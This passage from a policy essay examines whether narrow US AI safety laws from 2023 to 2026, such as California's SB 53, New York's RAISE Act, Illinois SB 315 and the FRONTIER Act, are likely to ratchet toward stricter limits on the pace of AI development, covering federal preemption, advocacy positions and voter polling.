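| Did the danger stay visible? | Yes, through thalidomide | Yes, through measurements of the ozone layer | Much less, once fallout declined | Only after Covid-19 |
| Who gained from a stricter rule? | Perhaps makers of older drugs | Makers of substitutes | No powerful industry | No powerful industry |
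| Was there a built-in way to tighten the rule? | No, but an agency was in place | Yes, scientific reviews and binding votes | Only a general pledge | A review, which led to a looser rule |
| What about those outside the rule? | Every seller in the US was covered | Trade restrictions and aid | France and China went on testing in the air | Private and foreign laboratories were free to continue |

These conditions are hypotheses, because it is easy to find conditions that fit four cases whose outcomes are already known. The climate research independently supports the second and fourth, since it also describes industries that benefit and fears about free-riding countries.

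A danger can stay visible because of a disaster or because someone monitors it regularly. Drug regulation depended on a disaster, and Congress could respond within a year because Kefauver had already spent three years working toward reform. The ozone treaty depended on measurements that continued whether or not anyone had been hurt recently. Incident reports could do the same for AI if people outside the government saw them, but Illinois will publish only anonymised totals.

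Some AI rules include a process for tightening them, but the process is weaker than the ozone treaty's. California's legislature will get yearly advice on updating its definitions, but can ignore it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could make its minimum requirements for safety plans stricter, but could not extend them to more companies by lowering the thresholds.

American chip controls are the nearest equivalent to the ozone treaty's trade measures, since Chinese developers want advanced chips that American companies design. But a country could escape the ozone restrictions by joining the treaty, whereas China would not get the chips by adopting safety rules or slowing its own development. The controls may slow China's progress, but they give it little reason to accept a common limit.

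AI guardrails are least likely to meet the condition that the next step gets cheaper. Better tests and trained auditors would make a strict safety gate cheaper, much as subsidies did for solar power. They would not reduce the main cost of a general limit on pace, which is the value of the progress it holds back. CFC makers could sell another gas, but an AI company has no substitute for a more capable model. If AI becomes more valuable every year, a slowdown will cost more the longer governments wait, and the companies that oppose it will have more money to fight it.

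## Have AI rules so far led to stricter ones?

State laws on frontier AI became stricter between 2025 and 2026, while the federal government went from a mandatory reporting rule back to voluntary promises. Legislators in California and New York voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but neither state ended up with such a ban. This history covers only about three years, too short a period to tell whether AI rules will develop like those on CFCs or those on nuclear tests.

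### A federal rule that lasted 15 months

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, involve outsiders in the testing and protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies made similar promises in September. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that made part of this mandatory. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and share the results of their safety tests.

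A voluntary promise had led to a stricter rule in about three months. But a ratchet also has to be hard to reverse, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

Two parts of Biden's policy survived. The states used the same compute threshold in their own laws, and the institute his government founded to test models continued as CAISI. Tech Times (2026) put CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year and reported that the House discussion draft of June 2026 would have raised it to $100 million.

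### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to get a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

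Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost. He thought a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

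Newsom's worry about false security is a version of the crowding-out argument, although he used it against a strict bill rather than a weak one.

A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. SB 53 also selects models by compute, so Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 would have applied to it. The bills differ mostly in their duties, since SB 53 requires disclosure and incident reports but omits SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement and outside audit. That suggests the strictness of the duties mattered more to Newsom than his veto message implied. He could reply that a disclosure law supplies the evidence he had asked for.

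### Three states and one template

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own release ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to a rewrite that removed the ban. The final law is weaker than the original bill but stricter than SB 53 on reporting deadlines.

Illinois copied most of the template and added yearly audits, which SB 1047 would have introduced in California. According to the Washington Examiner, Illinois legislators passed the bill, SB 315, in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the most alarming AI incident so far. Drug regulation, by contrast, needed the thalidomide disaster to become stricter. Illinois legislators could start from text that two governors had already accepted and concentrate on what to add. This is the best evidence of a ratchet in AI law, but it is not conclusive. Legislators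 in all three states were watching the same rapid progress and hearing from the same advocates, so Illinois might have required audits even if SB 53 had never passed.

Two other California bills from the 2025–26 session concerned AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. It would make audits more trustworthy but would not require any. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers, who would then get some protection in lawsuits. That version would have replaced some of a developer's liability with certification. Sacks objected to the same exchange when he told the companies to stop asking for an approval process.

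Other states loosened their rules or left them unchanged. On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination with one based mainly on notices to consumers. No court had yet ruled on the challenge to the 2024 law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

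In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with published safety plans and a 15-day reporting deadline. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

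| Date | Step | Compared with what came before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to Biden | First step |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Stricter: mandatory reports to the government |
| September 2024 | Veto of SB 1047 | Stricter bill blocked |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Weaker |
| September 2025 | SB 53, California | Stricter than existing law, weaker than SB 1047 |
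| March 2026 | RAISE Act rewritten, New York | Stricter than SB 53 on deadlines, weaker than the 2025 bill |
| May 2026 | Colorado's AI Act rewritten | Replacement by a weaker law |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on model review | Stricter than no federal review, weaker than Biden's order |
| July 2026 | SB 315, Illinois | Stricter: yearly audits |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Stricter duties, but would replace state laws |
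| November 2026 | Trahan's outline of a new version | Stricter, and would replace only weaker state laws |

### How a federal rule can replace a stronger state one

Preemption is the power of a federal rule to block or replace state laws on the same subject. It is the clearest way for a narrow rule to displace a stricter one, because Congress can create a modest duty and abolish a stricter state duty in the same bill, even if no one has lost interest in stricter rules.

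Republicans first tried to block state AI laws in 2025, offering no federal duty in return. They put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power.

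The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models in exchange for federal duties on large developers. Both the block and the federal duties on transparency and audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast. If capability doubled every four months, as in the earlier illustration, models would be about 500 times as capable by then. Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

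Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, called its position a "hard no", and a group of House Democrats working on AI policy said the draft could not be a basis for discussion. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

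Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't follow 50 sets of rules for one product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier laws, since only three states have them and those laws share most of their text.

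### What the July bill changed

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists three subjects on which states could not impose new obligations on developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on children, consumers and the use of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had objected to the June draft and now backs the bill, according to a later statement from her office.

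The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to protect laws already in force. A state ban on releasing dangerous models does not obviously fall under any of the three subjects. If California revived that part of SB 1047, developers would probably argue in court that it amounted to a verification rule.

The July bill also removed the three-year limit on preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would permanently restrict the states and would block their laws immediately, even though the federal system of verifiers would take years to set up. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, called the bill "a step in the right direction" but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

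Suppose the bill became law in March 2027 and blocked the Illinois law at once. The Illinois audits, due from January 2028, would never begin, and federal verifiers might not start their assessments until about September 2028, because licensing and compliance would take a year and a half. The bill's separate yearly compliance audits could start sooner, but for some time Illinois might still have weaker oversight than if Congress had done nothing. Once the verifiers started work, Illinois would have stronger oversight than under its own law, because they would judge whether safety measures are adequate, which the Illinois auditors would not do.

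### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that replaces this clause with "floor preemption", which would override only less protective state laws. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 72 hours, for example, the July text would stop a state from setting either a 15-day or a 24-hour deadline for the same reports. Floor preemption would still override the 15-day deadline but would allow the 24-hour one.

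Many laws are harder to rank by strictness. Illinois would require an audit of a frontier developer that earned $600 million but spent too little on AI to count as large under the July bill. The bill, however, would make developers report a theft of model weights even if it caused no harm, which Illinois does not. If courts compared the laws as wholes, they might strike down the Illinois audit along with the state's looser reporting rule. If they compared them duty by duty, each state would keep its stricter parts, and companies would still face rules that differ from state to state.

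*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

### Why that duty comes closest to pacing

Most duties in existing laws deal with a danger from a particular model, such as help with a biological weapon. Amodei and others expect recursive self-improvement to set the speed of the whole field. A company that had to disclose how much its models contribute to building their successors would give the government information about that speed.

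Disclosure alone would not slow companies down. A company could report that AI did nearly all its research and carry on. But enforcing a limit would require the same records. Suppose a company reports that a model finished training on 1 March and began writing code for the next one on 10 March. A disclosure rule would allow this, but under a 60-day waiting period like the one Amodei proposed, the company would have started 51 days too early. A legislature that already had audited records of this kind could turn the disclosure rule into a limit on pace by adding a waiting period.

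Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a similar idea in October, about three weeks before Trahan's outline. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the group's framework would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models while Clayton's task force worked out the government's relationship with developers. The group's demands had become more specific since September, when it asked the Senate for binding standards and independent evaluations but did not mention recursive self-improvement.

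Some members of the next Congress want to ban recursive self-improvement instead of requiring developers to disclose it. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate from Michigan, proposes a ban and an agency that could block releases and order a pause, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until other safeguards are in place. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework is much milder, since it would have developers report "unsafe" cases promptly.

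### What voters said

Most Americans want more AI regulation, but it is less clear that they want AI to advance more slowly. In the Annenberg survey mentioned earlier, 65 per cent of respondents, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Someone who wants audits or a moratorium could give that answer.

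Gallup came closer to asking about speed in 2025, when it had people choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. About 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The question presents a slowdown as a side effect of rules that people may want for other reasons, such as protecting their data. The answers therefore show that most people would tolerate slower progress, but not whether they want to limit it for its own sake.

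In an NBC exit poll at the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, more than half of voters said they gave AI and data centres a lot of weight in choosing candidates. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called them a "crucial or major factor". Because the question combines AI with data centres, a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would count the same as one afraid of losing control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The polling gives politicians a reason to act on AI, but little guidance on whether to choose guardrails or pacing.

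### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A narrow bill with Republican support therefore has a much better chance of becoming law before 2029 than a general limit on the pace of AI development.

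Some of that support exists. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write AI bills and, when an AI system malfunctions, to assess why so that Congress can respond quickly. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and authority for the government to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That authority would be a gate, and it could be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power if officials didn't have to show that the catastrophe was imminent.

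Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a House seat and will be in Congress in January. He proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. State legislators may move faster. In the same election, Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments.

### A first step or a distraction?

Several organisations that want much more than guardrails are also asking for guardrails. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential" risks. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, which they called a minimum. They also warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

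The Future of Life Institute kept asking for stricter rules after supporting these. It had already called for a ban on superintelligence, and twelve days after the letter its policy director demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). This is evidence against crowding out among committed advocates, but they are the people least likely to decide that the problem is solved.

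When the FRONTIER Act came out, Charlie Bullock of LawAI expressed the hope behind the first-step view, writing that the bill "shows how far the Overton window has shifted" (the window is the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable). The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that superintelligence can't be controlled. He called the bill a "positive step" because it acknowledges that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight, but he considered a power to shut models down only part of a complete solution.

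Others think narrow rules could do harm. Responding to Amodei's November plan, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project wrote that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Both criticisms appear in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Senator Bernie Sanders said that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not merely slow down. He and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal regulation is in place.

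Yoon objects that the plan is too weak, which is also a reason to add to it later. A stronger argument against adopting it at all is that an official certificate could persuade the public that a dangerous model is safe. That risk depends on what the certificate covers. An Illinois audit checks only whether a company followed its own plan, so it would be easy to misrepresent as proof of safety.

A draft bill from Anthropic shows why some advocates distrust narrow rules written by companies. Politico reported in October that the company had given lawmakers a text that would let the government halt a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and only from federal judges in Washington. The draft would also have preempted certain state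 laws. Anthropic defended it as a set of sensible policies it had advocated since June.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for stronger federal powers and wanted states to be "largely free to adopt stronger protections". Bullock, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, said he agreed with many of these proposals but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. Readers can check his prediction against the bills the company supports in 2027.

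### Officials who expect opposite effects

Opponents of regulation also disagree about whether narrow rules lead to stricter ones. According to the anonymous blog post cited earlier, *Artificial Intelligence Policy, Regulation, and National Security* (2026), Sacks told Trump in May that voluntary review could "harden into de facto licensing" and argued that a future administration could use the precedent as a weapon. If the report is accurate, Sacks feared that narrow rules could lead to stricter ones, as some supporters of a slowdown hope. The signed order bans licensing under its review provisions, which would fit that concern.

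Emil Michael, a vice chair of the government's AI task force, expects an executive framework to make stricter rules less likely. On 4 November, the day after the elections, he said the task force would soon publish all the laws that already apply to AI companies, to give Americans confidence that the companies would behave well. Otherwise, he warned, the 535 members of Congress might write a regulation that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

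Michael's remark is direct evidence that at least one senior official sees the administration's measures as a way to prevent stricter laws, but it doesn't show that the strategy works. Trahan published her stricter outline 15 days later, and Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill for mandatory reviews the same month. A framework could still succeed without changing the minds of legislators like these. A president who opposes strict rules can veto them, so the framework would only have to convince enough Republicans that an override is unnecessary.
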